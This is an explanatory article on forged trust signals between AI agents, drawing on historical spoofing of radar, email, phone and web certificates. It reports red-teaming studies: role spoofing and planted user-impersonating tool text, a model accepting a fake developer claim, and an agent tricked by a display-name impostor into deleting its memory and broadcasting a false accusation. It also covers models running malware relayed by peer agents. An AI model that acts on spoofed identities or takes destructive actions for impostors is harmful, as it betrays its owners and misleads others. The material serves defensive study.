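# Forged trust signals between AI agents

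## Trust signals between agents and what forging one means

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions and exchanges messages to carry out a task. Agents increasingly hand work to one another, often across company boundaries. For example, a traveller's agent may arrange a trip with a hotel's agent and a railway's agent. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, trace much of this communication to two standards. Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google proposed the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other.

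An agent that receives a message must decide how much to rely on it. A trust signal is anything the agent uses to make that decision, such as the sender's name, a password-like token, a digital signature or a familiar writing style. Impersonation means forging one or more of these signals so that a message or an agent appears to come from someone else. Kong and colleagues list agent spoofing among the risks that arise when agents from different organisations collaborate. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit foundation known for ranking software risks, included insecure communication between agents in its top ten for agentic applications and reported that spoofed messages had already misdirected whole clusters of agents.

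### A payment that passes through three programs

Suppose an employee asks her company to repay a $100 travel expense. A planning agent takes the request, works out the steps and passes the job to a finance agent. The finance agent checks whether a manager approved the expense and, if so, instructs a payment tool to send the money. The payment tool is an ordinary program with no language model, and it pays when an instruction passes its checks. The planning agent then receives a receipt.

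At every step, an agent or tool has to decide whether to believe a message it receives. The finance agent gets a request with the planner's name on it and must decide whether the planner wrote it. It then reads an approval, which may have reached it through another agent. The payment tool gets an instruction that appears to come from the finance agent. The receipt matters too, because a planner that accepts a fake one will tell the employee that her money is on its way.

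*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of experiments built around a very similar reimbursement. It distinguishes three things that are often lumped together under the word "trusted": which agents can deliver messages to which, whose approval counts, and who can make the tool act. An agent that forwards a signed approval may have no right to sign one. If the company requires two of three managers to sign, it makes no difference how many agents repeat that the expense is approved.

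### Four questions about a message

The payment is safe only if four questions all have satisfactory answers: who sent the request, whether the sender is allowed to make it, whether what the sender says is true, and whether the sender will behave well. A typical trust signal helps answer only one of these questions.

Authentication checks that a sender is who it claims to be, while authorization determines what an identified sender may do. A genuine planner, for example, may still not be authorized to request a $10,000 payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

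Agents can exceed a user's permission even when no attacker is involved. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, contains no malicious agent and no planted instructions. It tests whether every action in a chain stays within what the original user authorized. Its governing principle is that neither agreement between agents, nor the expectations attached to a role, nor completed preparatory work amounts to the user's permission. For example, the planner and the finance agent can agree that the $100 should be sent even though the employee asked only whether she was eligible for it.

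A message with valid credentials can still be false. In one of their studies, Zhu and colleagues gave two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super, claims relevant to a protected action such as a payment. Some claims were unsigned, and others came with authenticated, delegated authority. The official record, which the models could not see, sometimes supported the claim and sometimes contradicted it. Credentials raised the rate at which the models chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by about as much when it was true. The models could not tell the two cases apart because the visible text was identical, so the result shows how credentials affected their readiness to act. The study supplied proof of identity and delegated authority together, so it cannot separate their effects.

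A valid key, permission to pay and an accurate ledger do not guarantee that the finance agent will behave well. It may still pay the wrong account. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents, that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee what it will do next.

### Keys, tokens and replay

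Most technical trust signals depend on a secret. In the simplest case, two programs share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short checksum that it sends with the message. The receiver computes the checksum again and compares it with the one received. A match shows that someone with the key produced the message and that nobody altered it on the way. It cannot settle a dispute over which program produced the message, since either could have computed the checksum.

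A digital signature avoids that difficulty by using two keys. The finance agent uses a private key to compute a value from the exact text of its instruction. The matching public key lets anyone check that value but not produce a new one. If somebody changes $100 to $900, the check fails. However, the *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states that a digital signature does not protect against replay, which means resending a recorded genuine message so that the receiver accepts it a second time. The forger needs no key because the old signature still matches the old instruction, and a tool that checks only the signature will pay another $100.

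Making each message valid only once prevents replay. In a challenge-response exchange, the payment tool first sends the finance agent a number it has never used before, called a nonce, and the finance agent signs that number together with the instruction. A recording of the exchange will not work later because the number will be different. NIST counts random values, timestamps and sequence numbers as possible nonces. With a timestamp, the tool does not have to send a challenge, but a copy can still get through while the tool treats the timestamp as recent, unless the tool also remembers what it has already accepted. A sequence number requires both sides to keep count. A random challenge requires an extra message each way, but no synchronised clocks or shared count.

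The signature must also cover the terms of the approval. If the finance agent signed only the nonce, a forger who could tamper with the message in transit might attach a different instruction to it. The payment tool in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues therefore checks that the signed approval names the claim, the requested action, the object and its version, the scope and a time limit. Even then, a freshness check only tests the approval's age. If a manager withdraws consent a minute after signing, the approval is still recent and genuine, but it no longer reflects the manager's decision.

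A bearer token is a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, wrote the standard definition, under which anyone who has the token can use it in any way that any other holder can. Their standard therefore requires encryption in transit, and they warn against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers tend to log. They also warn that a service that legitimately receives a token may present it to another service, which wrongly accepts it as intended for itself. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, points out that bearer tokens and fixed API keys (strings that let a program call a service) do not prove identity, and that people often leave them readable in configuration files and logs. Proof of possession, a fresh demonstration that the sender holds a private key without revealing it, removes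 this particular weakness.

How much may a receiver conclude from each of these ingredients? Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) worked this out in *A Logic of Authentication*, a formal system for analysing security protocols. Applied to the payment, their reasoning runs as follows:

- The tool believes that a certain public key belongs to the finance agent, and sees an instruction signed with the matching private key. It may conclude that the finance agent *once said* this, perhaps a year ago.
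- The tool also believes that the signed text is fresh, for instance because it contains the tool's own nonce. It may now conclude that the finance agent *believes* the statement at present.
- The tool also believes that the finance agent *has jurisdiction* over the matter, meaning that it is an authority whose word should settle it. Only now may the tool act as though the statement is true.

Jurisdiction is an assumption made by the system's designer, and a signature does not establish it. Moving from a fresh statement to a present belief also requires assuming that senders believe what they say. Burrows and colleagues state that they make no attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants. Their logic gives a precise account of a message's origin and timing, but it treats authority and truth as premises and does not cover good behaviour.

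### Where the forger stands

How hard a signal is to forge depends heavily on the forger's access. An *outsider* can only see traffic. A *participant* can also send messages, perhaps because it has its own account on the same network. An *insider* controls a genuine agent and its keys and permissions.

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) distinguish a passive eavesdropper from an active saboteur, who can intercept any message and is also a legitimate user. In their simplest example, A sends B a secret that only B can decrypt, and the protocol requires B to return it encrypted for the sender. An eavesdropper learns nothing from this exchange. But a saboteur can get the secret without breaking the encryption, by intercepting the message and sending the encrypted secret to B under its own name. B then returns the secret in a form the saboteur can read. Dolev and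 Yao show that putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text prevents this attack.

An insider is a harder case because its signatures are real. The insider may be a dishonest operator, a thief who has taken over the finance agent's machine, or an attacker who has manipulated the agent through the text it reads. *VET Your Agent* (2025) observes that the credentials in current industry schemes all rely on the host being honest. This includes the A2A protocol and its agent cards, which are files in which agents describe themselves. The owner of the computer running the finance agent can therefore sign instructions that the agent never produced.

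An outsider who only listens has not yet forged anything. The threat depends on how useful the recordings would be once the listener finds a way to send signals. The table assumes that the observer can read the full signal, which encrypting the connection may prevent.

| Signal | What the receiver checks | What an observer gains by recording it |
|---|---|---|
| A name, such as "finance agent" | That the name is one it expects | The whole signal: the observer can put the same name on any message |
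| A bearer token | That the token is valid and has not expired | The owner's access, until the token expires or the issuer cancels it |
| A signed message with no freshness check | That the signature matches the text and the public key | One genuine message to send again unchanged, but no power to alter it or sign another |
| A signature over a fresh challenge and the message | The signature, and that the challenge is the one just issued | Nothing reusable, provided that challenges never repeat |
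| A behavioural habit, such as a style of phrasing | That the message resembles earlier ones | Examples to imitate, which become more useful as they accumulate |

The behavioural habit differs from the other signals because an imitation can be more or less convincing, so the receiver has to decide how close a resemblance is enough. Someone without the private key, by contrast, cannot produce a valid signature at all.

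### Copies, sessions and identity as text

People and ordinary servers raise these problems too, but agents add others, and the first is working out what a signal identifies. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things. The *model* is the trained artefact, with its weights and architecture. The *configured agent* is a model with its instructions, tools and credentials, so the planner and the finance agent are different configured agents even if both run on the same weights. The *running process* is one execution on one machine at a given moment. *Delegated identity* is authority that a person or organisation has granted, such as the employee's permission to claim $100, and a model, a configured agent or a process can carry it.

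A signal can be reliable for one of these and useless for another. Workload identity systems, which issue short-lived credentials to running processes, authenticate "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it. A fingerprint, meaning a statistical pattern in a model's behaviour, may reveal which model wrote a message without distinguishing the planner from the finance agent. A network address is not an adequate substitute either, because, as *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) points out, several agents may share a device and one agent may use several devices and sessions at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an identity record that covers the agent instance, its operator, the human or process that authorized it, its tools, the scope and duration of its authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions.

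Agents are harder to identify than people because they can be copied. An operator can run the same configured agent as thousands of simultaneous processes, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that uniqueness cannot be enforced without tying an agent to particular hardware. If two copies of the finance agent hold the same private key, the payment tool cannot tell their signatures apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that systems increasingly create, clone and destroy agents for single tasks, which makes long-lasting credentials unworkable. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent holders of an identity, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

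Many agents also keep no memory between sessions. An accountant who has dealt with a colleague for years would notice an odd request from them. An agent without memory has no such history to draw on unless the surrounding software stores and supplies it, so any continuity has to come from keys and records outside the model.

Finally, a language model reads claims about identity as text, in the same stream as everything else. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models tend to judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different source. A model can also read the date or the signer's name in a signed approval, but the mathematical check of the signature takes place elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving four models approvals with invalid proofs, over 48 tasks in which the underlying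 claim was false. Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the protected action and GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% of trials, but Nemotron 3 Super requested it in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests because it verified every proof in ordinary code before acting, so this result is not evidence of good judgement in the models. For the $100 expense, it is a strong reason to put the signature check in the payment tool rather than in the finance agent's instructions.

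## How earlier communication protocols were spoofed and repaired

The finance agent had to decide whether to believe the name on a message, a problem much older than AI agents. Engineers have worked on it for aircraft, computer networks, email, telephones and the web, and in each case somebody found a way to forge the signal they had chosen to rely on. Designers of agent systems are now choosing among much the same repairs that were made to those earlier systems.

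### Friendly aircraft and the relay problem

A radar operator can see that an aircraft is approaching but not whose it is. In September 1939, days into the Second World War, British fighters shot down two British planes in what became known as the Battle of Barking Creek. The Royal Air Force was already developing a remedy called identification friend or foe (IFF). It used a transponder, a radio set in the aircraft that replies when a radar pulse reaches it. The earliest version amplified the pulse and sent it back, which stretched the aircraft's blip on the screen. The Mark III, the standard Allied set for most of the war, returned a pattern of pulses selected in advance.

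If a transponder marks a plane as friendly by sending a fixed reply, an enemy can copy that reply by recording it or by recovering a transponder from a wreck. Wartime transponders also answered anyone who knew how to trigger them, which could give away a plane's position. British night fighters carried a device called Perfectos that triggered German transponders and homed in on the replies.

The Mark XII system, which slowly replaced its predecessor in the 1970s, fixed this by making the correct reply change each time. The radar sends a varying challenge, and the transponder computes its reply with a secret key loaded beforehand. A recorded reply therefore fails against a new challenge. A nonce prevents replay in the same way.

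However, the reply proves only that some transponder with the key has answered, not that the transponder is in the aircraft on the radar screen. In a relay attack, an enemy plane receives the challenge and radios it to an accomplice, who transmits it to a friendly aircraft elsewhere. That aircraft answers correctly, the accomplice sends the answer back, and the enemy plane broadcasts it. The attacker does not break the encryption or learn the key, and every message is fresh.

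In *Security Engineering*, Anderson tells the best-known story of such an attack, which he calls "MIG-in-the-middle". In the late 1980s, South Africa was fighting in Angola and Namibia. According to the story, Cuban-flown MiGs got through South African air defences by relaying the challenges they received to Angolan batteries. The batteries sent the challenges to South African bombers overhead and relayed the bombers' replies back. The story is best treated as folklore, because Anderson heard it from a South African air force officer and acknowledged in later editions that others dispute it. The weakness follows from the design of the exchange, whether or not the story is true.

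Timing offers a partial defence. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a detour to an accomplice 150 kilometres away and back adds a millisecond to the reply. Given a genuine transponder's response time and the aircraft's distance, a receiver can reject a reply that arrives too late. This method, called distance bounding, requires precise knowledge of normal delays, so it is much less useful on the internet, where those delays vary by milliseconds.

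Challenge and response also could not show why an aircraft failed to answer. The aircraft may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. *Who Goes There*, a US government report on friendly fire that draws on the Persian Gulf War, notes that long-range surveillance can sometimes track an enemy plane from takeoff. Tracking provides evidence of identity without requiring the aircraft to send anything, so this evidence is harder to forge with a radio.

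### The name missing from a 1978 protocol

The MiG story may be untrue, but a relay attack on a computer protocol is fully documented. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published the protocol in 1978 to let two parties on a network prove their identities to each other. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a party's public key but only that party can decrypt it.

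*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) sets out the protocol's seven messages. Four fetch public keys from a trusted server, and the other three handle authentication. Here {X}Kb means "X, encrypted so that only B can read it", and Na and Nb are nonces that A and B choose.

1. A sends B {Na, A}Kb.
2. B sends A {Na, Nb}Ka. Only B could have read Na, so A concludes that it is talking to B.
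3. A sends B {Nb}Kb. Only A could have read Nb, so B concludes that it is talking to A.

Lowe showed that B's conclusion does not follow. The intruder, I, needs an ordinary account on the network and the ability to intercept messages. The attack begins when A opens a normal session with I.

1. A sends I {Na, A}Ki.
2. I decrypts this, encrypts the contents again for B, and sends B {Na, A}Kb. To B, this looks like A starting a session.
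3. B replies with {Na, Nb}Ka. I cannot read the reply, so it forwards the message to A unchanged.
4. A was expecting a message of exactly this form from I. It decrypts it, finds the right Na, and returns {Nb}Ki.
5. I now knows Nb and sends B {Nb}Kb.

After completing the protocol, B believes that it shares two secret numbers with A, but the intruder, I, knows both. Needham and Schroeder, and later Burrows and colleagues, had suggested using such numbers to authenticate the rest of the session. Lowe pointed out that if B is a bank, the intruder can include them in an instruction to move £1,000 from A's account to the intruder's own.

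The repair adds B's name to its reply, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}Ka. When I forwards it, A finds the name B in a message that should have come from I, and stops. I cannot change the name because it cannot decrypt the message. Lowe presents this as an instance of Abadi and Needham's general rule that if a message's meaning depends on someone's identity, the message should state that identity.

The flaw survived for 17 years, according to LORIA's *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack*. One likely reason is that analysts looked for attacks by outsiders, while the attacker here, I, is a registered user A has chosen to talk to. The logic of Burrows and colleagues did not account for untrustworthy participants. Needham and Schroeder's other protocol, which used shared secret keys, had a simpler weakness. *Attacking Authentication Protocols* (1996) gives the attack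 on that protocol as the classic example of a replay attack.

In his first paper, Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, then used an automatic checker to confirm that it was secure for a small system, and proved that this guarantees security for a system of any size. The conjecture had excluded attacks that exploit the encryption method. The extra name also does not help A tell whether the server's message contains B's current public key or is a replay containing an old key that somebody has since compromised, a problem Denning and Sacco noted in 1981.

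### Email sender addresses

An email has two sender addresses: the envelope address, which mail servers use while relaying the message, and the "From" address, which the reader sees. The sender's software writes both, and the email system of the 1980s checked neither, so a sender could forge either one by typing a false address.

*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes the three repairs engineers have since added. All three rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names.

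The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail for it. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the sending server is on that domain's list. SPF does not check the "From" line, which is the address the reader sees. A fraudster can therefore use his own domain in the envelope address, pass the check, and put a bank's address in the "From" line.

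DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature over the body and some of the headers, including the "From" line. A valid signature is strong evidence that the message is authentic, but without one, the receiver cannot tell whether the message is forged or the domain does not sign its mail.

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) deals with both gaps. It requires the domain in the "From" line to match the one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner publish an instruction for mail that fails: do nothing ("none"), treat it as spam ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject"). But if an owner sets "reject" for example.com and "none" for its subdomains, an attacker can write from an invented address at support.example.com. If an owner applies the policy to only half of the failing mail, the attacker can just send more, as Länge and colleagues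 note.

Many domain owners have published a DMARC record but do not enforce it. Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 of the most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, but only 14.8% ended the year with the full recommended setup, which refuses all failing mail and asks for reports. Nearly nine in ten domains never changed their configuration in those eight months. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports that 458,467 of the top million domains had a record in July 2026. Only 46.9% of these, or about a fifth of the million, enforced DMARC at all, and the enforcing share had fallen slightly over the previous month.

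Berezin attributes the plateau to the rules meant to spread DMARC. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require a record from anyone who sends them 5,000 or more emails a day, but they accept a policy of "none". The most common record in his data, published word for word by 58,064 domains, contains only that policy, so their owners receive no reports. Owners have reason to be cautious about stricter policies, since a mistake in their SPF or DKIM settings would cause receivers to refuse genuine mail, and mailing lists tend to break the checks. That risk justifies starting with "none" and reading the reports, but not staying there for years.

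The amount of forged mail that remains is harder to estimate. Valimail's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) reports that the company blocked 2.53 billion suspicious emails in a year, but this is a vendor's count, and "suspicious" covers more than the forged addresses that DMARC targets. DMARC Report (2026) cites an FBI figure of over $893 million in losses to AI-enabled crime, but that total also includes voice cloning and deepfakes.

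Universal enforcement would not end email fraud either. A criminal can register a domain that resembles a bank's, set up all three protections correctly and pass every check, because the checks confirm only that the message came from the criminal's domain.

### Caller ID

Telephone networks had a similar weakness because caller ID shows whatever number the calling side supplies. Networks cannot simply block every call whose displayed number differs from the line it came from, because some mismatches are legitimate. For example, a business may want its main number to appear when an employee calls from another line.

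The US repair is called STIR/SHAKEN. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed by the FCC, the US telephone regulator, explains how it works. The telephone company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record with the caller's number and a letter grade, called an attestation. The company at the other end checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam. A company needs an administrator's approval before it can get the certificate required to sign calls.

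The letter grade shows how much the signing company claims to know. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that robocalls (automated calls) were less common at the higher grades in traffic from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus products.

| Grade | What the signing company claims | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
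| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

The grade carries some information, but the caller pays the phone company that assigns it. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried a deepfake of President Biden's voice. Lingo had accepted a customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. In TransNexus data, the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls.

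The FCC puts most of the blame on companies that tolerate or assist fraud, but it also says that even honest companies face a "knowledge gap". A customer may get a number from one company and place calls through another, which has no record of who holds the number. Or the customer may buy service from a reseller several steps removed from the company that signs the calls. In both cases, the signer vouches for information it doesn't have. The FCC proposes to let the company that assigned the number issue a certificate that the caller can show to the signer, and to stop signers from relying on general assurances like those Lingo accepted.

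Some forged calls came through genuine signers that had been hacked. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises the work of the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls back to their source. About 75 of its traces in 2025 involved a spoofed number with an A grade, and about 45 involved spoofed A-grade calls from a hacked calling platform. A few companies were still signing with revoked certificates. The group traces only a sample of suspected illegal calls, so these counts show which kinds of abuse occur but not how common they are.

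Adoption is growing but remains uneven. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the scheme, counted more than 1,900 authorized companies at the end of 2025, over 550 of them new that year. TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, the highest share it had recorded. According to TNS (2026), another vendor, the seven largest carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they exchange, while smaller ones sign around 20%. Part of the gap is technical, because the system works only on networks that use the Internet Protocol, and a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature.

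Removing bad signers has been slow. STI-GA reports that in 2025 seven companies faced revocation after the FCC removed them from a database of providers, while 99 lost their authorization over unpaid fees and another 99 over missing financial data. None of these actions was for signing a false number. The FCC has since become more active. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency cut off eight companies that had ignored requests to trace illegal calls. But the Traceback Group came across 30 or more new companies in an average month of 2025, so expelling individual offenders may not achieve much on its own.

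The FCC (2025) acknowledged that call signing can reveal whether a number is spoofed but often does not tell people who is calling. A scammer who rents a number in the ordinary way is entitled to the highest attestation level, A.

### Web certificates and the DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to verify that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, which states that the key is the bank's and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers come with a list of authorities they accept. In 2011 any authority on the list could sign a certificate for any website, so an attacker only had to compromise the least secure one to forge a certificate for any site.

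DigiNotar was a small Dutch authority on that list. Intruders broke into its systems and used them to issue certificates for other people's sites. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* summarises the interim findings of Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated. Fox-IT found traces of the attack from as early as 17 June, and found that the intruders had obtained 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. Browsers accepted the certificates as genuine because DigiNotar's own systems had signed them.

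Someone who controlled part of the network could use a false certificate for Google to intercept a user's connection to Gmail and read everything that passed, while the user saw a valid certificate. According to International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*, investigators found about 300,000 internet addresses that had sent requests to Google under these conditions, 99% of them in Iran.

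DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July but told nobody. It revoked some of the false certificates but missed the one for Google, as the security company F-Secure noted at the time. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) recounts that the news came out when someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a warning about the certificate and described it on a forum. The warning appeared because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the keys that real Google sites used. Most other websites had no such protection.

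De Tomas Colatin explains in *DigiNotar (2011)* that many of the false certificates the intruders had issued were impossible to find, so browser makers rejected every certificate DigiNotar had ever issued, including those on Dutch government websites. The company went bankrupt.

Certificate Transparency, which the Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, addresses exactly this ignorance. It requires authorities to enter certificates in public logs that anyone can read. It works as follows:

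1. Before a certificate goes into use, the authority submits it to several independent logs. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to include it within a fixed period, usually a day.
2. The website presents these promises along with its certificate. Chrome has refused new certificates without them since 2018, and other major browsers have similar rules.
3. Website owners, or services that work for them, watch the logs for certificates that they never requested.

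A log must not be able to delete an embarrassing entry later. To prevent this, it computes a hash of each certificate, a short value that changes completely if anything in the certificate changes. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single value represents the whole log. The log signs and publishes that value. To prove that a certificate is in a log of *n* entries, the log needs to supply only about log₂ *n* hashes, or around 30 for a billion certificates. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

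If browsers had enforced this in 2011, they would have rejected the intruders' certificate for Google unless it was logged. If it was logged, Google would have seen that a Dutch company it had never dealt with was vouching for its site.

Certificate Transparency detects false certificates but does not stop an authority from issuing them. An attacker can still use a false certificate until it is revoked, and the system does little for a small website whose owner never checks the logs. A dishonest log operator might also show different people different versions of the log, which they would discover only by comparing what they received. A fraudster can also get a valid certificate for their own domain, and the logs will record it like any other.

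### Patterns that recur

These systems have little technology in common, yet they failed in similar ways, and the $100 reimbursement could fail in the same ways too.

- *A static signal gets copied.* Pulse patterns, "From" lines and phone numbers all worked until somebody had a reason to imitate them. An agent's name in a message is no stronger than a "From" line. The lasting repairs all make the sender compute something with a secret.
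- *A fresh signal can still be relayed.* Adding a name stopped Lowe's attack because A could then notice that it was in the wrong conversation. A transponder that answers every valid challenge has no way to notice. A finance agent that signs whatever challenge it receives is in the transponder's position, so its signature needs to name the intended recipient as well as the payment.
- *The issuer can be the weak point.* DigiNotar lost control of its signing systems, while Lingo signed without checking. Receivers could not tell either failure from normal operation by examining a signature. It took outside evidence to expose them, which is an argument for public logs and for tracing.
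- *Partial adoption leaves a gap.* As long as many honest senders have no credential, a receiver cannot afford to reject everyone who lacks one, and the forger simply leaves it out. A company that lets a few older agents send unsigned requests has the same problem with all its agents. The gap closes only when receivers start to refuse, and the history of DMARC suggests that rules which merely require a record will not bring them to that point.
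- *An authenticated sender may still be a fraudster.* Domains, phone numbers and certificates are all cheap to obtain honestly. Better authentication pushes criminals from borrowing other people's identities towards using their own, which makes them easier to trace afterwards but does not make the first message any safer to believe.

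## Names, roles and claims of authority in messages between agents

An email receiver can check a sender's name against records that the domain's owner publishes, but many teams of AI agents have no comparable check. The receiving agent sees a name, a job description or a place in the conversation, and on that basis treats the message as a colleague's work.

### How an agent recognises a colleague

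Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) note in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* that agents often identify their peers by role descriptions and the context of the conversation, both of which an attacker can spoof. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) give typical examples in *TAMAS*, a benchmark of attacks on teams of agents. They built teams in two software frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, and defined each agent by a name and a job description. In one AutoGen arrangement, the agents speak in a fixed order. In another, the current speaker chooses the next one with a handoff message, and all the agents read the same conversation.

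In a team of AI agents, a finance agent might recognise the planner by the word "planner" in front of a message, by a sentence about what the planner does, or by the planner's usual turn just before its own. An attacker who can place text in the conversation can copy the name and the description. If the text arrives in the planner's turn, the finance agent may take it for the planner's message even without them.

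### Why a model cannot check a name by reading it

The software around a language model joins the user's messages, the model's replies and tool results into the single stream of text that the model reads. It inserts a special marker and a word for the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool", at the start of each message. Someone can plant text in a web page that looks like a marker, but the software will not convert it into a real one. The model therefore has the information it needs to tell a user from a tool. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that even a two-layer network could recover the role by looking back to the last genuine marker.

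The researchers found that models do not reliably use the real markers to tell who sent a passage. Models also go by its style and content, as Ye and colleagues had found, and by text that merely looks like a marker. In ordinary training data all these clues point to the same sender, so a model can learn to use the unreliable ones without making a mistake. The researchers tested this by asking models where a passage had come from. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the content.

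In a further test, the researchers planted text posing as the user inside a tool's output, using office tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. A model may refuse a harmful request whoever sends it, so they also measured how often each model obeyed the real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the planted requests and 28.6% of the user's, and GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% and 49.8% respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished between the two better, carrying out 43.2% of the planted requests and 65.5% of the user's. The attacker in these tests could insert any text, and the tool did not filter it, which is more freedom than some real tools would allow.

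The planted text impersonated a user rather than another agent. But even a model that interpreted the markers perfectly could not answer the finance agent's question, because the markers separate users from tools and do not identify individual agents. If the planner's request arrives as a tool result, the word "planner" in it is ordinary text that a stranger could also write.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes how a model can correctly answer that it cannot verify someone's claim to be its developer, and later accept the claim anyway. After accepting it, the model claimed to see its own hidden settings and described its surroundings as a Linux-style cloud server, although the experiment was running on a Windows machine.

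### A false owner in a new channel

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested what happens when agents with real powers have to judge who is talking to them. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with a group of agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and could run commands, manage files, send email and chat on Discord, a messaging service. An agent's owner was the person who had set it up. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's memory and operating instructions in text files the agent can edit.

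The eighth case study involved an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord users can change their display names freely, but each account keeps a fixed ID. Ash noticed that the ID had not changed and refused again.

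The researcher, still using the name "Chris", next opened a private channel with Ash, and this time Ash accepted the impostor as its owner. Ash shut down the system on request and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. The impostor was then able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to what Ash could see. The private channel contained neither the earlier conversation nor the suspicions Ash had formed there, so Ash inferred ownership from the display name and the tone of the messages. They argue that neither trust nor distrust carries over between channels. In the successful check, Ash seems to have compared the message with earlier ones in the same channel rather than looked up Chris's real ID. That comparison was impossible in the private channel, which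 had no earlier messages.

In a later experiment, another researcher used the same trick to pose as Chris and told Ash about an invented emergency involving a named person. Ash sent the accusation to everyone on its mailing list, and within minutes participants in the study were asking about it. The false warning came from the genuine Ash, so checking the sender would not have helped the recipients.

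The demonstration of the display-name attack involved one agent and a human impostor, so it does not indicate how often such attacks would succeed. However, it shows that an agent can pass an identity check and fail the same check an hour later, which a test confined to one conversation would miss.

### Harmful requests from a peer agent

Ash was fooled about who was speaking. Models may also be too compliant even when they correctly identify the speaker as another agent. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), in which Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get agents to run malware on a test machine.

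They tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models. Every model served as an agent that could run commands, and the harmful request reached it by three routes:

- The user sent it directly.
- The agent found it in a document that the attacker had tampered with, while answering an innocent question.
- A first agent found it in such a document and passed the command to a second agent, which was able to run it.

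The researchers wrote six versions of the request and tried each up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if the malware ran even once. The right-hand column below totals their results for each combination of model and version.

| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Combinations in which it ran |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 |
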